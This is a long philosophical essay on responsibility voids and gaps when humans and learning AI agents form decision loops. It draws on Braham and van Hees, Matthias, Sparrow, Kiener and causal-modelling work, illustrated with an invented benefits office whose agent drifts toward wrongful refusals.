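Braham and van Hees call a procedure complete if it never leaves a responsibility void, and uniform if everyone who is responsible for any feature of an outcome is responsible for exactly the same features. They prove that with at least three possible outcomes, every procedure that is both complete and uniform has a dictator, meaning somebody who can force any of the outcomes whatever the others do. An organisation that shares out power can therefore exclude voids only by allowing fragmentation, in which different people are responsible for different features of an outcome.

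The proof supposes that a procedure is complete and uniform, so somebody is responsible for each feature of the outcome, and the same people are responsible for every feature. Braham and van Hees assume that a person who does everything possible to bring about outcome *x* also minimises their chance of causing "anything but *x*". If some other outcome results, that person is not responsible for its failing to be *x*, and so is not responsible for any of its features. So when everyone does everything possible to bring about *x*, *x* must happen, since otherwise nobody would be responsible for the result.

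So the whole group can force *x*. Suppose the smallest group that can force *x* has more than one member, and that one member tries for *y*, the rest of that group for *x*, and everyone outside it for *z*. A fourth outcome is impossible, because nobody would have tried for it and nobody would be responsible. The longest part of the proof shows that people who get their way against this sort of opposition could have got it against any opposition. The result therefore cannot be *z*, because then the outsiders could force *z* against a group that can force *x*. It cannot be *x* either, because then an even smaller group could force *x*. The result must be *y*, so the single member can force *y*. Similar reasoning, with the same member trying for *x* and everyone else for *z*, shows that this member can also force *x*. This contradicts the assumption that the smallest group has more than one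 member. Each outcome therefore has one person who can force it, and it must always be the same person, because two people cannot both have the power to force different results.

Braham and van Hees would keep shared power and give up uniformity. They consider voids worse than fragmentation, because a void would let culpable managers go free after a disaster like the Bhopal gas leak. But fragmentation makes people's responsibility hard to compare. Deciding whether the member who voted for Charlie is less responsible than the chair requires weighing one feature against another, and anyone hoping to escape blame can dispute the weights. In the benefits office, the caseworker might be responsible for refusing this claimant, the manager for demanding strictness, and whoever maintains the agent for letting it learn from unchecked decisions. All three answers would be correct, but the claimant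 would have no agreed way to compare them.

People can also be responsible for things they oppose. On this account, those who voted for Ralph Nader in Florida and New Hampshire in the 2000 US presidential election share responsibility for George W. Bush's victory, even though most of them were politically very far from Bush. They could have made themselves less likely to contribute to his victory by voting for Al Gore.

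### What a loop changes

The theorem guarantees only that some combination of choices leads to a void or to fragmentation, and people may never make those choices. Braham and van Hees describe three voters under a rule by which *x* wins with a single vote, while *z* needs all three. If all three vote for *z*, each expecting the others to do the same, all three are responsible for every feature of the result. Responsibility fragments only if they vote differently, for example if one of them chooses *x*. The theorem also counts every set of outcomes, however trivial, as a feature for which somebody must be responsible, although the proof does not need all of these features.

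Braham and van Hees make two other simplifications that matter more here. They assume that everyone has the relevant knowledge, and they set aside people's influence on each other. A mixed loop consists of such influence, and the participants often do not know about it. A 2026 theorem deals with mixed loops directly, but the older framework already gives some idea of what goes wrong.

In earlier work, Braham and van Hees described "epistemic" voids, in which everyone has a false but justified belief and therefore gives no weight to possibilities that matter. They judged the conditions for such voids too peculiar to worry about in committees, but they concede that this judgment is not very convincing elsewhere. The benefits office comes close to meeting the conditions. A caseworker who reasonably takes the recommendations for an independent opinion will see no chance that refusing a claim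 today will lead to more refusals next month. To that caseworker, no option looks better than any other for avoiding the drift, so the caseworker would be responsible for the refusals but not for the drift.

Repetition can also close a void. If the two friends missed each other every Friday for a year and never agreed on a place, people would stop calling it bad luck, because the friends could have chosen one between Fridays. A loop offers similar chances to learn, but the office may never hear about a wrongful refusal, whereas the friends know at once that they have failed to meet.

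The framework also assumes that every participant can be responsible for something, but an AI agent may take part in a decision without being able to bear responsibility for it. If software had cast the hiring committee's tie-breaking vote instead of the chair, perhaps nobody would have been responsible for choosing Ben in particular.

### Holding the group responsible

If none of the members is responsible, perhaps the group is. The philosopher Philip Pettit reached this view partly through a puzzle about committees. Suppose, in another invented case, that a panel of three hears appeals in the benefits office. It must refuse a claim if evidence was missing, the office asked for it properly and the deadline had passed, and it decides each point by majority:

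| | Evidence missing? | Asked for properly? | Deadline passed? | Own verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First member | No | Yes | Yes | Grant |
| Second member | Yes | No | Yes | Grant |
| Third member | Yes | Yes | No | Grant |
| Majority on each point | Yes | Yes | Yes | Refuse |

The panel refuses the claim although every member thinks it should succeed. Pettit argues that no member can be responsible for a verdict that all of them opposed. Braham and van Hees disagree. They argue that any member could have prevented the refusal by voting "no" on a point they believed to be true, and they consider such tactical voting reasonable. On their view, the responsibility void exists only for those who think such voting is wrong. Braham and van Hees may be right about many committees, but a panel that decides whether people are entitled to money has a duty to report the facts as it finds them. Pettit's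 view seems stronger for such a panel, unless its members could have halted the procedure once they saw that it would lead to a refusal.

Collective responsibility, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* (2005) explains it, attaches both the causing of harm and the blame to the group itself, without locating their source in the free will of its individual members. Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that some organisations are "group agents", which can act on goals of their own. *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible*, by Storrs-Fox, applies this idea to the British infected blood scandal, in which the National Health Service gave contaminated products to thousands of patients despite a known risk. Many doctors, managers and politicians contributed, and each may have been only slightly culpable. Storrs-Fox thinks only the British state was fully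 culpable for harm on that scale.

He extends this to groups that include AI agents. People do not usually consider a dog culpable for dirtying a carpet, because a dog has no understanding of right and wrong, and many philosophers believe that current AI systems have none either. An organisation can have this understanding through its human members. But he holds that it is culpable for a particular action only if it could have applied that understanding to that action, which requires people in suitable roles. In the benefits office, the caseworker can consider whether each refusal is fair, and the manager, whose job includes monitoring the decisions as a whole, can consider whether the rise in refusals is fair. If the office handed that monitoring to software, it might still be culpable for single refusals but no longer for the trend.

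Storrs-Fox objects to the simpler approach of treating the human members as a group agent and leaving the software out, because there may be no such group. The left-handed employees of a company do not form an organisation with goals of its own, and they would not become one if software took over all the right-handed employees' jobs. *Uncovering the gap* (2025) denies that AI raises a separate problem, arguing that apparent gaps in responsibility for AI systems reduce either to the problem of many hands or to the question of whether collective agents can be responsible.

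Critics of collective blame worry that it lets the members escape blame. Thompson objects to holding *only* the organisation responsible, partly because its members bear many of the consequences whatever their part in the harm, but he does not object to fining or condemning organisations as well. Storrs-Fox thinks it is right to hold many of the people in the blood scandal responsible for their own roles, and that the group is culpable in addition to them.

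They still disagree about what calling the organisation a moral agent adds. Thompson doubts that it makes much practical difference, since a fine can compensate victims and deter misconduct either way. Storrs-Fox thinks it also makes sense of people's anger at a state or a company. The benefits office could restore the claimant's payments and explain the mistake under either view. But a public office pays its fines with public money, and unless somebody also examines what the manager and the caseworker did, a fine may give neither of them much reason to act differently.

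## The responsibility gap and the appeal to earlier choices

The problem of many hands can arise without any machine. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias, a programmer turned philosopher, argued that machines that learn would create a further problem, because they can do harm that no human was able to predict or control. His argument does not depend on how many people were involved.

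### The argument

Matthias starts with how people assign responsibility for ordinary machines. A manual describes what the machine will do, and anyone who uses the machine as instructed accepts responsibility for the results. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible. For example, someone who burns down their house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but the candle's maker is responsible if the candle explodes.

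This arrangement stops working when a machine keeps learning after it leaves the factory, because no manual can describe what it will do. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, who therefore misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will fall overall, but could not have predicted this wait. The wait isn't necessarily a defect either, because a machine that learns by trial and error has to make some errors.

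Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, makes a similar argument about weapons. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered, perhaps because guarding them would take too many resources. He considers the programmers, the commanding officer and the machine, and concludes that nobody could justly stand trial. His reason for excluding the humans differs from Matthias's. He thinks that the more a machine's actions come from its own ends and reasoning, the less anyone else can be responsible for them.

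The two arguments share four premises:

1. A person deserves blame for a harm only if they had enough control over it and could have foreseen it.
2. For some harms that learning machines cause, no human had enough control or foresight.
3. The machine cannot deserve blame.
4. Somebody ought to be to blame for these harms.

If all four are true, there is a responsibility gap, a harm involving an AI system for which someone ought to be responsible but no one meets the conditions for responsibility. Matthias thought that society could not realistically give up learning machines and would have to face the gap. Sparrow concluded that armies should not use autonomous weapons, because a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it.

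A responsibility gap requires that somebody ought to be to blame, since many harms are nobody's fault. Matthias gives the example of a NASA operator who loses a remotely driven Mars vehicle in a sandstorm because radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive. Nobody is responsible, and society bears the loss.

The invented benefits office fits the argument only in part. The agent recommends and the caseworker decides, so a human has some control over every refusal. But nobody seems to have controlled or foreseen the drift, the rise in wrongful refusals over months as the caseworker and the agent influenced each other.

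### How much control blame requires

Vallor and Vierkant (2024), in *Find the Gap*, consider control and knowledge a distraction in the debate over responsibility gaps. They cite psychological research suggesting that people often act on influences they do not notice, such as hunger or a stereotype, and then sincerely give some other reason. They admit that researchers dispute how well these findings replicate. But if imperfect control and self-knowledge ruled out responsibility, people would hardly ever be responsible for anything.

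They prefer a view, taken from the philosophers Manuel Vargas and Victoria McGeer, that the main purpose of holding people responsible is to make them more responsive to moral reasons in future. A doctor who misses a diagnosis and cannot say why must still answer for it, and the patient's distress may make the doctor more careful.

This is a good objection to a very demanding version of the first premise, but not to a weaker one. The doctor had training, the test results and perhaps a colleague to ask. The caseworker had similar opportunities to get each claim right, but much less opportunity to notice the drift. The good effects of blame are not enough to justify it either, since blaming an innocent person might also make everyone more careful. Vallor and Vierkant do not recommend blaming innocent people. They think people can owe an answer for harms even when they do not deserve blame for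 them.

### Tracing blame to an earlier choice

The most obvious reply to Matthias and Sparrow is that somebody chose to use a machine they knew was unpredictable. Vallor and Vierkant note the usual response, which is that refusing to use such machines would mean giving up their benefits, possibly including greater safety. These benefits may justify using a machine, but they don't justify using it carelessly. Matthias concedes in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a lift without properly advertising its dangers, though he treats this as separate from responsibility for what the lift does.

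Tracing grounds responsibility for an outcome in an earlier choice for which the person was responsible. The standard example is a drunk driver who causes a crash while too impaired to control the car. The driver is still responsible, because they were sober when they chose to drink, and they knew that they would drive and that this could cause a serious accident. Tracing can also show that a driver is not responsible, for example if somebody else secretly drugged their tea.

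Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, extend this idea from one person's earlier and later actions to systems with many people and machines. They propose two conditions, tracking and tracing, that such a system must meet to be under meaningful human control.

The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that matter to those reasons. If the reasons or the facts had been different, its behaviour would have been different too. An image classifier that distinguishes wolves from huskies by whether there is snow in the background fails to track the right facts. Its answers may all have been correct so far, but it would label a husky in the snow a wolf. The benefits agent has a similar fault, because its recommendations should depend on whether the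 claimant is entitled to the money but instead depend on how the caseworker decided similar claims. When the caseworker's habits change, the recommendations change too, even though no claimant's entitlement has changed.

The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be in a position to understand what the system can do, what effects it may have, and that people may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. It is not enough for one person to understand the system and another to understand their responsibility. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but leave responsibility for its use to the commanders, while the commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. They say this is arguably a responsibility gap. The same could happen in the benefits office if the supplier knew how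 the agent learned but assumed the office was checking its examples, while the manager accepted responsibility for the decisions but believed the agent simply applied the rules.

Suppose a technician in the invented office connected the loop by setting the agent to use the caseworker's decisions as examples. The technician could have limited the examples to decisions an auditor had checked. Drift had not yet affected anyone's judgement, so the technician was in something like the position of the driver before the first drink. If the technician knew or should have known the risk, responsibility for the later refusals can be traced to that choice, even though the technician never handled a claim.

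Others could still be responsible. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that operators must check in advance whether a system will let them do what they ought to do. A pilot who neglects this check, and later cannot avoid a collision because of how the cockpit works, may be responsible for the collision. But pilots have to rely on engineers and inspectors, and designers must make such checks feasible. The manager therefore had a duty to ask how the agent learned, and the supplier had a duty to make it possible to find out.

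Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, also argue that one person can be indirectly to blame for what another person or a machine does, as when somebody sabotages a car that someone else then drives. They think this prevents people from escaping blame by deliberately acting through a machine. On their view, someone who sets up a machine to do wrong so that nobody will be responsible is responsible because they set it up that way.

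In a loop, it matters when someone made the earlier choice. A manager who renewed the agent's contract after two years had more evidence than the technician did, because the refusal figures were available by then. But the manager's idea of a normal refusal rate might also have shifted. Whether this excuses the manager depends on whether anything independent of the loop, such as the results of appeals, should have prompted a closer look.

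### Whether anyone could have foreseen the drift

Vargas has observed that nearly everyone in the free will debate relies on tracing. But in *The Trouble with Tracing* (2005), he argues that it often fails because the person could not reasonably have foreseen the harm when they made the earlier choice. One of his examples is a manager who lays people off cruelly. The manager is callous because he decided as a teenager to imitate popular boys who were callous. At fifteen, he could hardly have foreseen how he would one day treat his employees. The drunk driver example makes tracing look easier than it is, because everyone knows that drinking impairs driving.

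The technician is somewhat like the teenager, because the harm came months later, through other people's decisions, and began with an instruction that the manager had not yet given. But responsibility should not require the technician to have foreseen that a missing payslip would become a routine reason for refusal. A drunk driver is responsible for hitting a pedestrian without having foreseen which one. Thompson's standard for executives, that it is enough if mistakes of that kind were likely, seems right here too.

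By that standard, a professional who connects such a loop in 2026 has little excuse for not knowing that it might drift. Pagan and colleagues had described loops through training data by 2023, and Glickman and Sharot, as well as Sühr and colleagues, published their work a year later. A supplier that sells learning agents to public offices should know this research. A caseworker who agrees to a prompt asking whether the agent may learn from past decisions has no such duty, and probably thinks of the feature as a convenience.

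The size of the drift was as hard for the technician to foresee as for the manager. The research gave the technician a reason to measure the drift, but no reason to expect wrongful refusals to more than triple.

So the technician can be blamed for failing to take precautions against a known kind of risk. If the technician had arranged for an auditor to recheck a sample of claims every month, and the drift had still gone unnoticed, the technician would be more like a sober driver who has an accident. Without such an arrangement, it is still debatable how much of the harm the technician should be blamed for. People tend to blame a drunk driver who kills somebody more than one who gets home safely, although both took the same risk. Those who agree with this can blame the technician for all of the drift, while those who think it confuses fault with luck will blame the technician equally whether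 the extra refusals settle at 3.57 percentage points or at 10.

Tracing also requires an earlier choice that led to the harm, and some loops have no obvious one. The supplier may have switched learning on by default, in which case it made the choice and the office only failed to ask about it. A loop can also form through old files and office habits, without anyone choosing to create it. Someone may still have had the job of looking for such loops. If no one did, and the danger was not yet widely known, Matthias could be right that no human had enough control or foresight to be responsible. Such cases should become rarer as more people learn about loops.

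### Whether the machine could be responsible

If an AI agent could itself deserve blame, there would be no responsibility gap, even where tracing finds no human to blame. Vallor and Vierkant discuss Dane Leigh Gogoshin's proposal that a machine can be a responsible member of the moral community if it reliably behaves according to moral norms. Engineers have ways to produce such behaviour, so on this view they could in principle build responsible machines. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* responds to Sparrow's worry by arguing that there can be reasons to punish the robots themselves.

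Christian List compares AI systems with organisations. As Veluwenkamp and Hindriks report, he would permit powerful organisations to operate in high-stakes settings only if they are fit to be held responsible for what they do. He would apply a similar rule to AI systems, but would accept a legal representative who can be held responsible on the system's behalf. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks reply that nobody doubted the representatives' moral agency, and that having a representative does not make the system safer.

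Matthias (2009), in *From coder to creator*, proposed five criteria for holding machines responsible in a purely legal sense, without settling whether they have minds. Such an arrangement might help the claimant get compensation. It would not show that the agent deserved blame, just as an employer's liability for its staff does not show that the employer did something wrong.

Vallor and Vierkant object that behaving well is not the same as being a moral agent. A space agency might steer an asteroid away from Earth without making the asteroid responsible for its path. A responsible person understands why others object and uses that understanding in new situations. Vallor and Vierkant argue that current AI systems do not understand the reasons behind the feedback they receive and cannot feel shame or remorse when people blame them.

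Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, goes further, arguing that no system built by optimisation can be governed by norms. Her main target is language models trained on human feedback. This training combines accuracy, politeness, safety and everything else into a single score, so she infers that the model can only trade these values against each other. An agent governed by norms must treat some actions as impermissible whatever they would achieve, and must be able to stop when it is about to take one.

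This inference is not justified, because the score shapes the model during training, but the trained model need not calculate that score when it reads a benefit claim. It might have learned to rule out some actions entirely. Natural selection also favoured a single quantity, reproductive success, and it produced people who refuse to do certain things whatever they are offered. Vallor and Vierkant's more limited case against current systems is stronger, because it does not depend on what every future system will be like.

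Even if a machine deserved blame, the humans around it might deserve blame too. Sparrow holds that when an agent acts autonomously, nobody else can be responsible for what it does. That seems false when the agent is a person. If a manager knowingly puts a thief in charge of the till and the thief steals from it, the thief is fully responsible, and the manager is also to blame. In the benefits office, retraining the agent might stop the wrongful recommendations, but people would have to decide to retrain it, and they would still have to explain why they had not done so earlier.

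### Whether somebody ought to be to blame

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think the idea of a responsibility gap is incoherent. They define such a gap as a case where an artificial agent did something for which blame is fitting, but no human can be blamed. They argue that if blame is fitting, there is a reason to assign it, and that there can be a reason to do something only if it is possible to do it. So if blame is fitting, it must be possible to assign it.

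Veluwenkamp and Hindriks also explain why people believe in gaps anyway. Some people assume that every bad outcome is somebody's fault, and others overlook those who are indirectly to blame. Another mistake is to ask how much blame a human would deserve for doing what the machine did. Sparrow does this when he says that a human who bombed the surrendering soldiers would face a war crimes charge. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think that a young child is often a better comparison than an adult soldier, because young children are not full moral agents and people do not look for someone to blame in the same way when a child causes harm.

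The incoherence argument works against someone who says both that blame is fitting and that there is nobody to blame. But Sparrow can instead say that armies ought not to fight in ways that leave nobody responsible for the deaths, a rule an army can obey by not using the weapon. Likewise, the claimant can say that the office ought to have made somebody responsible for the overall pattern of refusals before it started using the agent. Understood this way, the claim that someone ought to be responsible is coherent and often true.

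Veluwenkamp and Hindriks prefer to speak of control gaps. An agent has a control gap when it has less control than the moral control it should have or imitate. Moral control is the ability to recognise moral reasons and act on them. The test for a gap is whether the agent exposes others to an unacceptable risk. A drunk driver has a control gap as soon as they get into the car, even if nothing goes wrong, whereas a careful driver who has an accident because the sun was in their eyes does not have one. Designers, manufacturers, regulators and others who make a machine's operation possible have a duty to prevent such gaps. If they fail, they are directly to blame for the gap and indirectly for any harm it causes.

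An auditor could find a control gap in the benefits office on the first day, whereas a responsibility gap would appear only after somebody had been harmed. The idea of a control gap is therefore more useful for prevention. However, it requires a standard for acceptable risk, and the office would have refused some people wrongly even without the agent. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks say that the standard for machines may be stricter than for people, but that leaves open how many wrongful refusals are too many. The idea is also less useful to a claimant who has already lost the money and wants to know who is responsible.

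Others divide the concept of a responsibility gap. Veluwenkamp (2025), in *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, separates the difficulty of identifying who is to blame from cases where control is in the wrong place. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish gaps in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility. These distinctions matter in the benefits office because finding someone to blame would not by itself explain the refusal rate to the public.

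### Whether the gap is new

In *Uncovering the gap*, Joan Llorca Albareda reduces the responsibility gap to one of two older problems, depending on what kind of agent an AI system is. He thinks that if AI systems are moral agents that can bear responsibility, the question is whether a collective that includes them can be responsible. If they cannot bear responsibility, whether or not they are moral agents, the gap is the problem of many hands. AI still adds some things for people to be responsible for, such as large databases and the criteria used in training, and its spread makes the problem of many hands more common.

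A case from Vallor and Vierkant helps test this. They imagine a doctor who invented and built a diagnostic system that no one else uses, and who cannot explain why it made a mistake. They think the doctor obviously must answer to the patient. This supports Llorca Albareda on answerability, since there is no uncertainty about who must answer when only one person is involved. It supports him less on blameworthiness, because the doctor may have taken every reasonable precaution, and then the unpredictability that worried Matthias remains even with only one person involved.

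The benefits office is mostly a case of many hands, but an unusual one, because each participant also changes how the others contribute next time.

### Answering without being at fault

Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, accepts that there may be nobody to blame but holds that somebody is still responsible. He argues that a person is morally answerable for a harm if they caused it and had an obligation to guard against that kind of harm. He calls this strict answerability because it does not require the person to have been at fault.

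Kiener's main example, which he takes from the philosopher Bernard Williams, is a lorry driver who kills a child through bad luck. The driver was careful but caused the death, and all drivers have an obligation to guard against accidents. Kiener thinks the driver owes the child's parents an answer, which might only be an acknowledgement that the driver did everything possible and failed. He thinks the parents are entitled to hear this from the driver even if they already know nobody was at fault.

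Kiener builds his argument on an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner. If a parent has a reason to take the children to the beach but does not, the reason does not disappear. It becomes a reason to do the next best thing, such as going tomorrow or at least apologising. Similarly, the lorry driver can no longer prevent the death, but would show disrespect by dismissing it as bad luck that had nothing to do with them. Giving the victim's parents an answer is part of the next best thing. Kiener presents this as the best explanation of what people expect from the driver, not as a proof. Other philosophers, such as David Shoemaker, hold that people are answerable only for what reflects their judgement, and the accident does not reflect the driver's.

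Kiener argues that even a small contribution to a harm is enough to make someone answerable for it. He imagines a self-driving car that crashes because Carol's software misclassified a brief gap in the fog as clear weather and made the car speed up, while Dan's fuel-efficient tyres had less grip than usual. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone. Carol and Dan are both answerable for it, and the testers, regulators and safety consultants who contributed may be too. Kiener concludes that harms involving AI typically come with an abundance of responsibility.

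Strict answerability suits a loop well because it does not require anyone to divide the extra refusals among the people involved. A person is either answerable or not, and even a small contribution is enough to create the duty to answer, though Kiener allows that a larger one may strengthen it. The manager, caseworker, technician and supplier all contributed, and all had some obligation to guard against wrongful refusals.

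Kiener recognises that, with responsibility so abundant, it may be impractical to hold everyone answerable, but picking out only a few would be arbitrary and unjust. He suggests that somebody suitable can volunteer, so that others can hold them answerable without that injustice. An office could also appoint someone in advance, as Thompson proposed for organisations in general.

### What the claimant would still lack

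Kiener thinks a fair and workable system of strict answerability might leave no need for blame, except where people's answers show that someone was at fault. He challenges those who believe in a responsibility gap to say what such a system would still lack.

Victims can get some of what they want even if nobody deserves blame. Sparrow says that the relatives of people killed in war are entitled to know who is responsible and what their reasons were. Vallor and Vierkant add that an injured person may care less about an explanation than about an apology, a remedy or a reform. The office could give the claimant all of these things.

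Strict answerability cannot give the claimant confirmation that somebody wronged them. If the manager, the caseworker and the technician each explain truthfully that they took reasonable care, the claimant will have heard three answers and found nobody at fault. It would then be unfair to blame someone just to satisfy the claimant. But the office would also find it convenient to conclude that nobody was at fault when somebody was. The technician should therefore explain what precautions they took when they connected the loop, which is also the information needed to trace responsibility.

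It also matters who answers for a harm. Vallor and Vierkant think the real gap in AI systems is a vulnerability gap, where nobody who could answer for a harm both has a relationship of trust with the victim and is exposed to the victim's reaction. A doctor who misses a diagnosis has to face the patient and may lose their reputation. If an automated system gives the wrong diagnosis, the professionals who evaluate it may never have met the patient, and perhaps none of them will feel obliged to respond.

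Being exposed to anger is not enough either. Vallor and Vierkant describe an airline desk agent who faces a stranded passenger but did not cause the problem, knows no more about it than the passenger, and has no power to fix it. The caseworker is better placed because they made the decision and can explain this particular refusal. But the caseworker may be nearly as helpless as the desk agent when it comes to the drift. The technician and the supplier could say much more about it, but the claimant will probably never meet them.

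Matthias later turned to companies that are hard to hold to account, telling The Irish Times (2023) that closing the responsibility gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple, and rich people who can afford to ignore the rules. The benefits office has to hear the claimant's appeal. Its supplier may also owe the claimant an answer, but the claimant has little means of getting one unless a law or contract requires it.

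## Causes and shares of responsibility in a loop

Kiener's strict answerability requires only that a person contributed to a harm. Anyone dividing compensation, or claiming that the manager in the invented benefits office contributed more than the caseworker, also has to work out how much each contributed. Methods for doing this come mostly from law and computer science, and many assume that influence runs in only one direction.

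### Tests for a cause

In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern use two elections to show where the but-for test, which Thompson applied to officials, works and where it fails. If a candidate wins 6–5, each of the six winning votes is a cause, because the candidate would have lost if that voter had switched sides. If the candidate wins 11–0, no single switch would change the result, so by this test no vote is a cause.

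The NESS test ("necessary element of a sufficient set") handles the 11–0 vote better. It counts something as a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the outcome. Any six of the eleven votes were enough to win, and each vote in a set of six is necessary because five would not have been enough. Every vote belongs to some such set, so all eleven are causes. Braham and van Hees chose the test for this reason. Similarly, if two caseworkers in the invented office could each refuse a claim alone, and both did, neither could deny being a cause by pointing to the other's refusal.

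Timing causes a different difficulty in another of Chockler and Halpern's examples, where Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have shattered it a moment later. Suzy broke the bottle, even though it would have broken without her.

A structural causal model can capture the difference. It is a set of equations that describe how each variable depends on others, used to compute what would have happened otherwise. In this example, Suzy's rock hits if she throws it, Billy's hits if he throws it and Suzy's has not already hit, and the bottle shatters if either rock hits. To find out what would have happened if Suzy had not thrown, we replace the equation for her throw with "she does not throw" and recompute the rest.

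Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's definition of a cause also lets us hold some other facts fixed during this test. Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. If we hold that fixed and suppose Suzy did not throw, the bottle survives, so her throw was a cause. No choice of facts to hold fixed makes Billy's throw a cause. But in a cruder model that leaves out whose rock hit first, both throws are causes, so the verdict depends on how much detail the modeller includes.

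Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani (2025), in *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems*, prove that a group's actions caused an outcome exactly when the group could have avoided it, provided everyone else behaved as specified in the model. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) uses a stricter standard, under which a person is responsible only if they could have prevented the outcome whatever anyone else did.

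These standards give different answers in the invented office. Given how the others behaved, the manager, the caseworker and the agent could each have prevented the drift. But neither the manager's restraint nor freezing the agent's examples would have guaranteed that, because the caseworker might have become stricter anyway. Only the caseworker, who makes every final decision, could have guaranteed that wrongful refusals would not rise. The standard that requires a guarantee therefore tends to single out whoever acts last, even if they had little influence over the rest of the process.

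### Degrees of responsibility and blame

All eleven voters caused the 11–0 victory, but each seems less responsible for it than a voter who helped to win 6–5. Chockler and Halpern define a person's degree of responsibility as 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that person. In the 11–0 vote, five other voters would have to switch before one voter's switch could change the outcome, so each voter has a degree of 1/6. In the 6–5 vote, no one else has to switch, so each of the six winning voters has a degree of 1. In a 1001–0 vote, each voter's degree would be 1/501.

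The six voters' degrees of responsibility add up to 6, so they are not shares. Degrees also don't measure how much someone contributed. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) describes an election where one person controls 1,000 votes and another controls a single vote. If the first person can split their votes, the second still has a degree of 1/2, because one change, splitting the 1,000 votes evenly, would make the single vote decisive.

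In the invented office, the manager, the caseworker and the agent each have a degree of responsibility of 1 for wrongful refusals rising by more than one percentage point. The rise would have been no more than one point if the manager had not made the request, if the caseworker had ignored the recommendations, or if the agent had not learned from the refusals. This is useful for prevention, because the office needs to change only one of these to stop the drift, but it doesn't help divide the harm among the three.

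Chockler and Halpern define a person's degree of blame as the degree of responsibility the person should expect to have, given what they believed before acting. They imagine a firing squad of ten marksmen who know that only one rifle holds live bullets, but not which. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the prisoner's death, and the others have 0. Each of the ten marksmen has a degree of blame of 1/10.

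A person's degree of blame depends on whether it is judged by what the person believed or by what the person should have known. A doctor who does not know that a drug is dangerous for people with high blood pressure has no blame for a patient's death when judged by the doctor's own beliefs, but may have a high degree of blame when judged by what the doctor should have known. The caseworker in the invented office believed the recommendations were independent opinions and, judged by that belief, has no blame for the drift. If the technician who connected the loop should have foreseen a 30 per cent chance of such a drift, the technician's degree of blame is 0.3.

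Chockler and Halpern say that these do not measure moral responsibility, because they leave out people's intentions and the alternatives open to them.

### Putting a loop into the equations

Chockler and Halpern, like Kerkhove and colleagues, consider only models without cycles. The equations of such a model always have exactly one solution, so they determine what would have happened after any change. The invented office has a cycle, because the rise in the caseworker's refusals, *h*, depends on the rise in the agent's recommendations to refuse, *a*, and *a* depends on *h*. An appendix to *Causes and Explanations*, an early statement of Halpern and Pearl's theory, extends the definition of a cause to models with cycles but does not test it on examples.

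One solution is to unroll the loop into dated steps. January's refusals affect February's recommendations, which affect February's refusals, and nothing affects its own past. *Temporal Causal Reasoning with (Non-Recursive) Structural Equation Models* (Gladyshev, Alechina and colleagues, 2025) shows that loops then cause no technical difficulty. But every "what if" question has to include a date. In one of the paper's examples, a medicine works only if the patient takes it on two consecutive days, so taking it every other day does nothing, however long the patient continues.

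In the office, too, the effect of a decision depends on its date. Suppose that the extra refusals have settled at 3.57 points and that each round trip takes a month. If the caseworker had ignored the agent this month, the extra refusals would be 2.57 points lower. If the caseworker had ignored it only in one month, eight months ago, they would be just 0.19 points lower today, because the loop would have rebuilt nearly all of the drift since then. An unrolled model therefore makes recent decisions look far more important than old ones. It also splits the caseworker's habit of following the agent into separate monthly acts, and so loses the habit itself, which is what people would want to criticise.

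Unrolling also requires a starting point, the correct delays and a decision about how long one step lasts. Someone has to work these out from the office's records, which is often difficult.

The alternative is to skip the history and solve both equations at once, as in the earlier calculation of the 3.57 points. Bongers, Peters and colleagues (2016) developed a general theory of models with such loops in *Theoretical Aspects of Cyclic Structural Causal Models*. They warn that the equations may have no solution or several, and that even a unique solution can be lost when the model is changed.

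The office's equations show how this could happen. At a loop gain of exactly 1, they reduce to *h* = 1 + *h*, which has no solution. At a gain of 1.1, the solution is −10, which would mean that the manager's request for strictness reduces wrongful refusals by ten points. In reality, wrongful refusals would grow every month, and the office would never reach that solution.

Researchers therefore usually add a condition. *From Ordinary Differential Equations to Structural Causal Models* (2013) derives causal models from the equilibrium states of changing systems, but only under assumptions about stability. *SCOUT* (2026), a method for discovering causes in systems with cycles, assumes that every mechanism is contractive (roughly, that it shrinks differences between inputs). This condition guarantees a single equilibrium, much as a loop gain below 1 does in the office example.

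Even then, an equilibrium does not show when each harm occurred. A claimant wrongly refused in the first week, before the agent had learned anything, was harmed by the manager's request but not by the loop. The equations also cannot show who pushed a group into the equilibrium it reached when several were possible. De Marzo and colleagues described such groups, which kept an opinion after the agents who had pushed it were gone.

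A "what if" question about a system in equilibrium can also be ambiguous. Mooij (2026), in *Causal Reasoning with Bipartite Graphical Causal Models*, illustrates this with a bathtub that drains as fast as the tap fills it. Someone could hold the water at a chosen depth by cutting the tub down to that height and letting it overflow, or by sealing the tub at that height and keeping it full. Both methods give the same depth but different flows through the drain. Mooij resolves the ambiguity by specifying which equation the change replaces, as well as the new value.

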